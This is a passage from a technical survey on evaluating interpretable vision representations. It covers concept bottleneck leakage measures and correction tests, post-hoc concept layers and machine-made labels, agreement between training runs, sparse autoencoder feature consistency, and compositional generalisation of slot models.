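The scores from video were similar on new simulations, between 0.19 and 0.37. Editing the wrong pair gave scores near zero, so the effects were specific to the chosen pair. Changes of length gave the highest score from video, but guessing the direction gave about 80% of that score, so what the model learned contributed least to this result. Recomputing the relation at every step removed most of the effect of deleting a spring, because the model gradually inferred the old spring again.

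The last column comes from a single training run of the same architecture on exact positions. The large gap suggests that the main weakness was in locating the objects and estimating their motion. To test this, Sood and Lee added noise to the exact positions. With more than about 1.7 pixels of noise, the model predicted motion worse than if it had assumed no springs. The positions taken from the slots were off by 3.8 pixels. Supplying the true starting velocities helped, and adding the true positions to them helped much less.

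Segmentation scores would hardly reveal this problem. The objects have a radius of about 18 pixels, so a disc-shaped mask of that size displaced by 3.8 pixels would still have an intersection over union of 0.76. That would be an excellent score for a slot model, but the position would be too inaccurate for reliable edits.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the true effect. For spring removals, the score was 0.42 in the fifth of cases with the largest effects and −0.06 in the fifth with the smallest. The average score therefore depends on which edits the evaluator includes.

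Even the scores from exact positions may overstate how well the method would work on other systems. Sood and Lee gave the model the simulator's rule for updating motion and the correct form of the spring force, so it had to learn only the springs' strengths and lengths. The method also assumes that a relation lasts throughout the clip, which excludes brief interactions such as collisions.

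## Checking that named concepts mean and do what their labels say

The trained scores in a concept layer may not match the names their designers gave them, even though having names makes the layer look easier to check than a set of slots. An evaluator of a score called "yellow beak" has to check whether the score is accurate, whether it responds to yellow beaks or to something that usually appears with them, and whether the final prediction uses it to mean "yellow beak".

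### Accuracy and correlates

To measure concept accuracy, evaluators usually count a score above 0.5 as "present" and compare the result with the true label. Accuracy can be misleading for rare concepts. If 5% of birds have a yellow beak, a score that is always 0 is right 95% of the time. The AUC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5.

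Neither measure rules out that a concept's score detects something correlated with the concept instead. Suppose half of the test images show water, and boats appear in 90% of the images with water and 10% of the rest. A score that detects water is then 90% accurate for "boat", but it is wrong on every boat on land and every empty lake. Measuring accuracy separately on those images reveals the problem. With a simulator, the evaluator can also render the same scene with and without the boat and check that only the "boat" score changes.

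The reference labels may themselves be faulty. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers and found that 72 used CUB, a set of bird photographs with some noisy, missing and subjective concept labels. In the common version with 112 concepts, all photographs of a species share labels, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. A photograph can therefore be labelled "yellow beak" even if the beak is out of view.

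### How a score can leak the answer

Suppose a model has to tell class A from class B, and its only concept is "striped". Half of the images in each class have stripes, so stripes say nothing about the class. The model gives these scores:

| | Images with stripes | Images without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Class B | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Concept accuracy is 100% and the AUC is 1. But the second decimal of each score reveals the class, and a nonlinear head (the part that makes the final prediction) can use it to predict the class correctly every time. A linear head can apply only one cut-off to the score, which limits its accuracy to 75%. If the evaluator replaces the scores with true 1s and 0s, the classes become indistinguishable and accuracy falls to 50%.

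This is leakage, and training can encourage it. Many concept models minimise the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, where $\lambda$ is a weight. Compared with scores of 0.90 and 0.10 for both classes, the leaking scores raise the average concept loss (cross-entropy) by only about 0.00006, while the class loss can fall by as much as 0.69. The increase in concept loss would outweigh that fall only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 11,000.

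*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger $\lambda$ reduced leakage but did not remove it. When $\lambda$ was above about 10, the models often learned the main task poorly or leaked more. Leakage was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed relevant concepts from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple for the true rule.

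In one medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts, so the model may store that information in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information $I$, comparing how much the score $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the class $y$ with how much the true concept $c_i$ does. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

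$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat{c}_i) - r(c_i)\big), \qquad r(a) = \frac{I(a; y)}{H(y)}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the share of the class's entropy $H(y)$ that $a$ accounts for. True stripes provide 0 bits about the class, the scores provide 1 bit and the entropy is 1 bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares concepts with each other:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; q(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - q(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad q(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

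Subtracting the true relationship matters because real concepts overlap. Birds with a yellow breast often have a yellow belly too, so a link between the two concepts' scores counts as leakage only if it is stronger than the link between the true concepts. Papers usually report both leakage scores averaged over concepts.

Mutual information must be estimated from a finite set of images. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on distances between nearest neighbours. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues needed an estimate they could minimise during training. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), they replace each score with a narrow Gaussian curve, add up the curves to get a smooth density for each class and for all images, and average the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities.

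The estimate depends on the width of these curves, which Moreau and colleagues set to $1.06\,s\,N^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $N$ is the number of images. With 1,000 images, the width in the stripes example is 0.11, more than five times the gap of 0.02 between the classes. The smoothing hides the gap, so the estimated CTL is about 0.01 instead of 1. A nearest-neighbour estimate adapts to the spacing of the data and should detect the leak if the scores contain little noise.

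Even exact values of CTL and ICL can miss leakage. If one of 112 concepts reveals the class completely and the others leak nothing, the average CTL is 0.009, so evaluators should publish the score for each concept. Both measures also miss information that can only be decoded by combining several scores. Suppose two scores each contain a tiny random shift up or down. The shifts have the same direction for class A and opposite directions for class B. With equal numbers of images in each class, neither shift alone reveals the class or the other shift. The shifts therefore add nothing to CTL or ICL, but a head that compares them can always identify the class.

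An older measure, the oracle impurity score, trains small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores. Parisini and colleagues tested it on models that cannot leak in this way, because their heads train separately on true concepts and receive only yes-or-no answers. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, but the oracle impurity score was not.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage without estimating mutual information. The evaluator shuffles the concept labels between images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the class, so accuracy above chance means that the concept layer is passing on class information that didn't come from the labels. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept labels from a pretrained model instead of people, leaked strongly in the paper's tests. The shuffling test measures how much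 a design can leak, which may differ from how much the original model leaked.

### The correction test

The correction test, also called a concept intervention, measures how leakage affects someone who uses the model:

1. Record class accuracy with the model's own concept scores.
2. Choose an order for the concepts, either at random or starting with those expected to help most.
3. Replace the first concept's scores with the true values and measure accuracy again.
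4. Continue until every concept is correct, and plot accuracy against the number of corrected concepts.

Marcou and colleagues keep the replacement values within each score's normal range by using its 5th and 95th percentiles in the training data. In the stripes example, these percentiles are 0.09 and 0.91, and accuracy still falls to 50%.

To summarise the end of the curve, Parisini and colleagues train a separate head of the same kind on true concepts. Their intervention score is the accuracy of this reference head minus the model's accuracy after full correction. They then compared pairs of models that looked alike on ordinary measures:

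| Data | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (numerical data) | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0.00 and 0.30 |
| dSprites (2D shapes) | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0.00 and 0.14 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0.00 and 0.67 |

In the last pair, one model did no worse than the reference after full correction, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight data sets, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For the oracle impurity score, the range was −0.06 to 0.82.

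The intervention score can miss leakage. In the stripes example, a head trained on true stripes also reaches only 50%, so the score is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ despite the maximum possible leakage. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole curve, including accuracy before any correction.

### Concept layers on frozen backbones

A post-hoc concept layer is a small projection on a frozen backbone, followed by a trained head. Designers usually have no concept labels for the target images, so they train the projection on another data set that has them or take labels from a vision-language model. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the projection faithful if it predicts the true concepts on the target images as well as possible.

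Class accuracy is a poor guide to whether named concepts mean and do what their labels say. The researchers replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the head. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the backbone without a concept layer, and standard concept layers were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. Random directions work because enough random mixtures determine the original features, just as $p+b$ and $p-b$ determine a disc's position $p$ and brightness $b$, so the head can undo the mixing without using any concept.

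A head fixed to the correct rule cannot compensate in this way. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested one on drawn objects with a known shape, colour and texture, where each of 36 classes is a combination such as "red striped square":

| Training labels for the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the target images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
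| True labels on visually different patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

None of the failures is visible when the trained head is used. Concept accuracy is also misleading. It is 85% for the layer trained on labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, even though the correct rule does little better than chance with that layer (0.03). Each object has one shape, one colour and one texture, so only three of the ten possible concepts are present, and answering "absent" every time would be 70% accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. They attribute this to its training on natural photographs, so it might do better on photographs.

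Faithfulness and leakage are separate problems. When the layer had no concept errors on the target images, a leakage score called NICC was still 0.56, because the trained head used extra information in the concept scores. When the correct rule replaced the trained head, NICC was zero even for the unfaithful layers. This second result holds by definition, since a fixed rule cannot learn to use leaked information, but it shows why a leakage score can't be used to verify that a concept has the right meaning.

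Schmalwasser and colleagues test whether a concept layer trained on other data is likely to transfer, without needing concept labels on the target images. They train a classifier to tell the training images from the target images using their backbone features, and convert its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance, $2(1-2\epsilon)$. The distance is 0 if the classifier only guesses and 2 if it is always right. A large distance is a sign that the concept layer may not transfer. On the drawn objects, the distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy, but the comparison included pairs with matching training and target data, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

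### Labels from vision-language models

Mistakes in machine-made labels do most damage when they follow a pattern. If a labeller marks "boat" wherever it detects water, the concept layer learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a projection trained on machine labels $\tilde{c}$ is also optimal for the true labels $c^*$ if the errors are unrelated to every backbone feature $f_j$:

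$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\,f_j\big] = 0.$$

This explains why the layer trained with 25% random errors did well, although such errors do not exactly meet the condition. Random flips change the expected label from 1 to 0.75 and from 0 to 0.25, so the errors are related to the concept. The scores move towards 0.5 but stay on the correct side of it.

One proposed way to choose a labeller is to rank the candidates by the average correlation between their errors and the backbone features. Grounding DINO had the lowest average, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so it ranks first even though it did worst with the correct rule. An average over many concepts and features is probably too coarse for choosing a labeller.

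Skirzyński and colleagues tested the effect on corrections, using drawings of robots that belong to one of two types. They knew which body parts determined the type, so they could supply true concept values whatever labels a model had trained on:

| Concepts used in training | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correcting all uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
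| Those an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With CLIP labels, supplying the true concept values reduced the model's performance almost to chance. The three automated lists used a different model design from the first two, which may explain part of the drop. However, two other designs, tested on every list, also lost 8 and 11 points after full correction with CLIP labels.

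Substituting true values could lower accuracy because they contradict CLIP's labels or because they erase leaked information. To separate these explanations, the researchers rounded each model's own scores to yes or no. The yes-or-no answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have relied on details of the scores that rounding removed. Some of those details may be legitimate, since a score of 0.55 may reflect a blurry image, and rounding it to 1 discards that uncertainty.

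### Training against leakage

Moreau and colleagues added their smooth estimate of task leakage to the training loss of a concept layer on CLIP. They fine-tuned CLIP instead of freezing it. One task was to sort news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology. On average, the new loss reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss did not target it.

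The concept "athletic performance" illustrates the change. Early in training, its scores differed between food, music and technology articles, with food scoring highest, though nothing about athletics explains why. By the end of training, the three score distributions were nearly the same.

Low leakage scores are weak evidence here, because training minimised one of them and the estimator can miss small gaps. The correction test provides more independent evidence. Of four methods, only the paper's own method improved steadily as true values replaced the predicted concept scores. One competitor became less accurate, and a label-free model barely changed.

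But the "true" values were similarity scores from pretrained models, for 195 concepts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet suggested. The rising correction curve shows that the head uses the concept scores consistently with those labels. If a labelling model confuses "athletic performance" with pictures of stadiums, neither the leakage scores nor the correction curve would show the error.

### The case for extra information

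Leakage may be useful when the concept list is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a list without "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles. A model that uses only the listed concepts has to be less accurate, however well it predicts them. The robot experiment shows the same limit. 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that no concept in the annotator's list described. With every listed concept correct, the model was right for 77% of those robots and 92% of the others.

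Espinosa Zarlenga reduced CUB's list to 22 concepts and added 500 unlabelled units beside the concept layer. The resulting model classified 73.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and its concept scores had almost the same AUC (0.937 and 0.939). He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In the notation of a later paper, $C$ stands for the true concepts, $\hat{C}$ for the scores, $Z$ for the extra units, $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the class and $-i$ for all concepts except $i$:

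$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid Z, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Sufficiency (left) means that the extra units hold any information about the class that the image contains but the listed concepts don't. Localisation (right) means that each concept's contribution stays in its own score, where a person can change it.

These conditions describe the information in the layer, but the head's predictions might still not depend on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a loss that penalises wrong predictions when all concepts have their true values. Without this loss, correcting concepts had almost no effect on the model with 500 extra units, but with it, accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts. He argues that such a model is as interpretable as one without leakage.

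His evidence includes a comparison of the head's weights. For each bird species, an average of 4.31 of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.45 for two separately trained models without leakage. This comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. If all units range from 0 to 1, five weights of 1 can contribute at most 5 to a class score, while 500 weights of 0.02 can contribute up to 10. A person who reads only the concept scores could miss most of the reason for a prediction.

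*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled leakage about the class when the concepts are insufficient to predict it, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. This position seems reasonable for a model that people will correct, because correcting a "red" score that also contains information about "edible" would change both.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

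*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harmful corrections. For example, suppose the class equals a single concept, whose score is wrong for 10% of images. An extra unit flags exactly those images, and the head reverses the concept whenever the flag is on, so the model is always right. If a person corrects the scores, the flag stays on, the head reverses the corrected values, and accuracy falls to 90%.

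Both conditions hold exactly in this case. The true concept determines the class, so the extra unit has no missing information to supply, and once the flag is known, the score provides all the information about the class. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss would discourage this solution because it penalises errors after full correction. But it doesn't limit errors after partial correction, and most users would correct only part of a long list.

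Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. They measured harm as the increase in average class loss over its value before any correction:

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Largest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fully corrected concepts | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
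| The same, plus a penalty on harmful steps | Not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

The added penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. Class accuracy was about 78% with or without the penalty. Harm was generally greater when the concept list left out more information about the class.

The figure of 91.2% makes the harm seem worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly at one point. But the loss is an average over images, so a small increase can hide a large one on a few of them. An evaluator should also count how many correct predictions become wrong after each correction.

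### How to read a correction curve

If extra information can be legitimate, a correction curve needs a reference line showing the accuracy of a head trained on the true values of the listed concepts. On CUB with 22 concepts, Marcou and colleagues found that a linear head reached 84.9%. Their model, which has 20 extra units, started at 68.2% and passed 90% after full correction, so it probably used information from outside the list. A more flexible head trained on the true concepts might also exceed 84.9%, so the evaluator should base the reference line on the best head available.

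| Shape of the curve | Likely reasons | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to the line | The head uses the concepts much as intended | Leakage scores, because some leakage can remain |
| Ends above the line | The model also uses information from outside the list | How much the prediction changes when only the extra units change |
| Stays flat | The head ignores the concepts, or few scores needed correction | How many values the corrections changed |
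| Falls | Corrections erase leaked information or create unfamiliar combinations | The model's own answers, rounded to yes or no |
| Falls, then rises | Corrected scores conflict with uncorrected ones or with the extra units | Other orders of correction, and individual images |

Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance after correction as certain evidence of leakage, which seems too strong. In the news experiment, a model trained independently to prevent leakage also became slightly less accurate after several corrections. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one of two related concepts can produce a combination the head has never seen, even when the concept list is complete.

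Curves on CUB may also overstate how much a person's corrections would help. All photographs of a species share the same labels, so each correction can reveal something about the species that is not visible in the photograph. A person looking at the photograph could not always supply that correction.

People also make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on which concepts they get wrong as well as how often. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, and each answered correctly for about 80% of the robots' concepts. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections did, while the language model's produced 11%. Most of the language model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often.

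## Testing when the true variables are unknown

Photographs and ordinary videos rarely come with a record of every object's position, size and colour, so an evaluator cannot compute most of the earlier scores on them. The evaluator can still train the readout several times and compare the runs, test it on combinations of objects absent from its training data, or score only the labelled attributes. A model can pass all these tests without recovering the true variables.

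### Agreement between training runs

Suppose a method identifies the factors $z$ up to some equivalence class. One run produces the codes $c_A = h_A(z)$ and another produces $c_B = h_B(z)$, where both functions belong to that class. The codes of the two runs are then related by

$$c_B = h_B\big(h_A^{-1}(c_A)\big).$$

For each of the three standard classes, undoing one allowed change and applying another is also an allowed change, so two runs that both recover the factors up to a class must agree with each other up to that class. For example, if one run describes a disc by $(3b, -2p)$ and another by $(p, 5b)$, reordering and rescaling convert one into the other. If two runs differ by more than the class allows, at least one of them failed to recover the factors up to that class.

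Two runs can agree with each other without recovering the true variables. Suppose the true variables are position $p$ and brightness $b$, which are independent and have equal variance. If both runs return $(p+b,\; p-b)$, their MCC with each other is 1, but the MCC of either run with the true variables is only 0.71.

Different training runs can make the same mistakes because they share an architecture, a loss, a data set and, in a hybrid model, a frozen backbone. Principal component analysis of the backbone's features returns the same components every time, apart from their signs, whether or not they correspond to anything in the scene. Allowing a linear map between runs weakens the comparison further, because any two invertible linear readouts of the same features then match exactly, even if their weights are random. An evaluator should make the same comparison for principal components and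 for untrained readouts, and credit training only with agreement beyond what these baselines reach. Repeating the test on a second backbone also helps, although backbones trained on similar pictures may share biases.

Runs can also agree because they share a wrong assumption. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* gives the example of a chest X-ray, which depends on the patient's disease and on how deeply the patient breathed in. The disease may also affect how deeply the patient breathes. A method that assumes image regions are independent once the disease is known could therefore mix disease with breathing in every run.

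The runs must also start from different random weights. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined a type of sparse autoencoder known for producing similar features in every run, and found that the similarity came from a shared starting point rather than the special design. On DINOv2 features, the special autoencoder's mismatch between runs was 0.243, compared with 0.433 for an ordinary autoencoder with random starting weights. When the ordinary autoencoder started every run from the same cluster centres, its mismatch fell to 0.068, with almost no change in reconstruction quality.

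### How Kori and colleagues tested their slots

Kori and colleagues used agreement between runs to test probabilistic slot attention. Their module fits a mixture of Gaussians to the patch features of each image, with one Gaussian per slot, so each slot has a mean, a spread and a weight. Pooling these mixtures over all images gives one large mixture of slots for the whole data set. If the slots follow such a mixture and the decoder meets some technical conditions, their theorem guarantees that the slots are recovered up to their order and an invertible linear map with a constant shift. The theorem mainly restricts how the slots are distributed, whereas Brady and colleagues' theorem restricts how the decoder uses them.

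The first test used 1,000 synthetic examples in two dimensions. Five clusters of points stood for five types of object, and each example contained points from three of the clusters. The mixtures from five runs looked the same apart from rotations, shifts, stretches and flips, all of which the theorem allows.

They then tested the models on two sets of rendered scenes, CLEVR and Objects Room. They had no true factors for these scenes, so they trained each model with several seeds and computed slot MCC between the runs. In the table below, an additive decoder is one that decodes each slot separately and adds the results, and PSA-Proj is a variant of probabilistic slot attention.

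| Model | Decoder | CLEVR | Objects Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | Additive | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Slot attention | Not additive | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Probabilistic slot attention | Additive | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| PSA-Proj | Additive | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| PSA-Proj | Not additive | 0.56 | 0.44 |

All the scores are well below 1, even though this version of slot MCC does not penalize linear mixing within a slot. The basic probabilistic module did no better than ordinary slot attention, since the difference of 0.02 on CLEVR is smaller than the reported spread of 0.06. The theorem does not require an additive decoder, but PSA-Proj's agreement was lower without one on both data sets. The clearest evidence for the method is its lead over ordinary slot attention on CLEVR without an additive decoder (0.56 against 0.23), but ordinary slot attention was slightly ahead on Objects Room. With a transformer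 decoder, which is also not additive, agreement on CLEVR reached 0.73, so the decoder seems to matter at least as much as the mixture.

### Unsupervised disentanglement ranking

An older method uses agreement to choose between models. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, designed it for variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few noisy codes and penalise the information those codes carry. Their unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) has four steps:

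1. Train models with several settings, using many random seeds for each.
2. Pick other models with the same settings to compare each model with.
3. For each pair, fill a table with the similarity between every code of one model and every code of the other, and compute a score from it.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

The evaluator ignores codes that carry almost no information. For each remaining code, it squares the largest similarity and divides by the sum of all the code's similarities. It then averages the results over both models. The score is high when each code has a single clear counterpart. A code with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes $0.81/1 = 0.81$, while one with similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.25.

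Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models. On the two data sets with known factors, its rankings correlated at 0.54 on average with those of four supervised scores. The supervised scores correlated with each other at 0.67 on average, so UDR did almost as well without any labels. Even five comparisons per model gave a usable ranking.

The method works because training a variational autoencoder tends to align its codes with the directions that change the image most, much as principal component analysis does. Successful runs therefore end up with the same codes, while unsuccessful ones mix them in different ways. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other kinds of model. A slot readout trained only to rebuild features lacks the penalty that variational autoencoders place on their codes, so a high UDR would be weaker evidence that a run had succeeded.

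UDR also cannot identify one good model among many bad ones, because the good model would resemble none of the others, and it does not penalise missing factors. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, used UDR to steer training and found that the models consistently learned the factors that change the image most and ignored the rest. One result had a UDR of 0.899 but a mutual information gap of 0.198 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.210. On drawings of simple shapes, the first round of training found only horizontal and vertical position. They then selected images in which those codes hardly varied and trained again, which found size, and a further round found rotation and shape. An evaluator can use the same method to look for variables that every run has missed.

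Estermann and Wattenhofer report that UDR correlated negatively with supervised scores on a rendered version of the robot-arm data. They propose a check that needs only one model. The evaluator draws each code independently from the values it takes on real images, decodes the new combinations, and trains a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary reconstructions. If the codes match independent factors, the classifier should do no better than chance. But codes that mix factors can also pass. For example, if position $p$ and brightness $b$ were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the codes $p+b$ and $p-b$ would pass.

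### Consistency of features on frozen networks

Most work on agreement since 2025 concerns sparse autoencoders, which matter here because they too are trained on frozen networks. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, match features between runs by the cosine between their directions and average the result. They compared this agreement with true recovery on synthetic data:

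| Learned features | True features | Recovery of true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the top row, the runs agree less than their recovery suggests. Recovery is an average over the 80 best matches, while agreement covers all 160 features, including 80 that no true feature determines. If agreement averaged 0.95 over one half and 0.59 over the other, the overall average would be 0.77. When a readout has spare codes, low agreement may reflect only the spare ones, so the evaluator should inspect each code's agreement separately.

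On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, agreement was about 0.80 for the best design. This figure is favourable because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Common features may agree partly because every run is biased toward learning them. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered almost none of the true features except the most frequent ones.

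Other studies found much lower agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, and almost none when 256 could. An agreement figure therefore describes a particular configuration, not the backbone. It also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. For a network that designs molecules, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.237 between runs, only slightly above the 0.214 for random features.

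Features that don't match individually across training runs may still match as a group. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. But the unstable features from different runs spanned much the same subspace, along different axes. For a hybrid model, this pattern would support a claim about a block of codes but not about any single code within it.

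Average agreement can also hide disagreement about the most important features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in five language models, runs shared 47–63% of all features but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones. A few extremely large activations dominate one direction in these models, and each run divides that direction differently. By contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction. Both findings can be true because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from thousands of features, and those samples would rarely include many of the top 50.

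Features from different runs can have matching directions but affect a network's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested for this by removing a feature from a frozen image network, separately removing the matching feature found by another sparse autoencoder run, and comparing the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, compared with none when the matches were shuffled.

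Li also gives a cheaper test at the layer where the features are removed. Its error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their sizes. If $c = 0.99$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.61, far above the limit of 0.25, even though the directions are almost identical. This test predicted the wrong outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, so evaluators can use it to screen pairs before running the full comparison.

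### New combinations of familiar objects

A slot that describes a cup should describe it equally well when the cup is beside an unfamiliar object. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model is guaranteed to pass this test. The training images must include every possible state of each object, but they need not include every combination of states. For example, they could show a cup and a plate each at every position, but always close together.

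The argument has four parts:

1. On the training combinations, each slot recovers one object up to an invertible function, $\hat{z}_k = h_k(z_k)$. This follows from an extension of Brady and colleagues' theorem, so each pixel must depend on at most one slot. The set of training combinations must also be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members.
2. Training covered every state of each object, so each $h_k$ is defined for all of them. The correct slots for a new combination are therefore $z' = (h_1(z_1), \dots, h_K(z_K))$.
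3. An additive decoder, $\hat{f}(z') = \sum_k \varphi_k(z'_k)$, draws each slot in the same way whatever the others contain, so it draws the new combination correctly.
4. The encoder $\hat{g}$ may still give the wrong slots for that image, because training never asked it to encode one like it. An extra loss corrects this by recombining slots from two training images, decoding them, encoding the result again and penalising any change:

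$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \big\lVert \hat{g}(\hat{f}(z')) - z' \big\rVert^2.$$

Many slot models, including DINOSAUR with its simpler decoder, fail the third requirement because the softmax that produces their masks lets one slot affect how the others appear. The theory also doesn't cover scenes where objects hide one another.

The researchers tested the argument on drawings of two objects that never overlapped. They trained slot attention on a narrow band of combinations and measured how well nonlinear probes could predict each object's properties from its matched slot:

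| Model | R² on training combinations | R² on new combinations | Reconstruction R² on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard slot attention | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the extra loss as well | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone barely helped, as expected, because the encoder still failed on new images. The scores on training combinations are identical, so testing only those would have missed this failure. Some of the 0.99 may come from the narrow band, where one object's properties largely predict the other's, a link that new combinations break. However, the score does not subtract what a slot reveals about the other object, so it tests only half of slot identifiability.

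To run such a test on photographs, the evaluator can remove every training image that shows a particular pair of objects, such as a cup and a keyboard, and train the readout and probes on the rest. The probes should then work on the removed images without retraining. The evaluator needs labels for which images contain the pair and for whatever the probes predict. The test shows only whether the readout generalises, because the pretrained backbone has probably already seen cups beside keyboards.

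Without labels, the evaluator can use the extra loss as a test. For a model that reconstructs features, the evaluator recombines slots from two photographs, decodes them into features and passes those through slot attention again. The slots should come back unchanged, apart from their order. If they don't, this suggests that the encoder and decoder do not treat slots as separate parts. But a model that always puts the left half of the image in one slot and the right half in another would pass perfectly, even though it cuts objects in two.

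### Scoring only the labelled attributes

Many data sets have labels for only a few attributes, such as object class and location. The evaluator can compute the usual scores for those attributes, but they can look better than they would with a full list. In the earlier disc example, codes 2 and 3 both mixed position with brightness, and DCI disentanglement was 0.59. If nobody had labelled brightness, codes 2 and 3 would appear to encode only position, and disentanglement would be 1. Completeness would still show that position is spread over two codes, but nothing would show that they also encode brightness.

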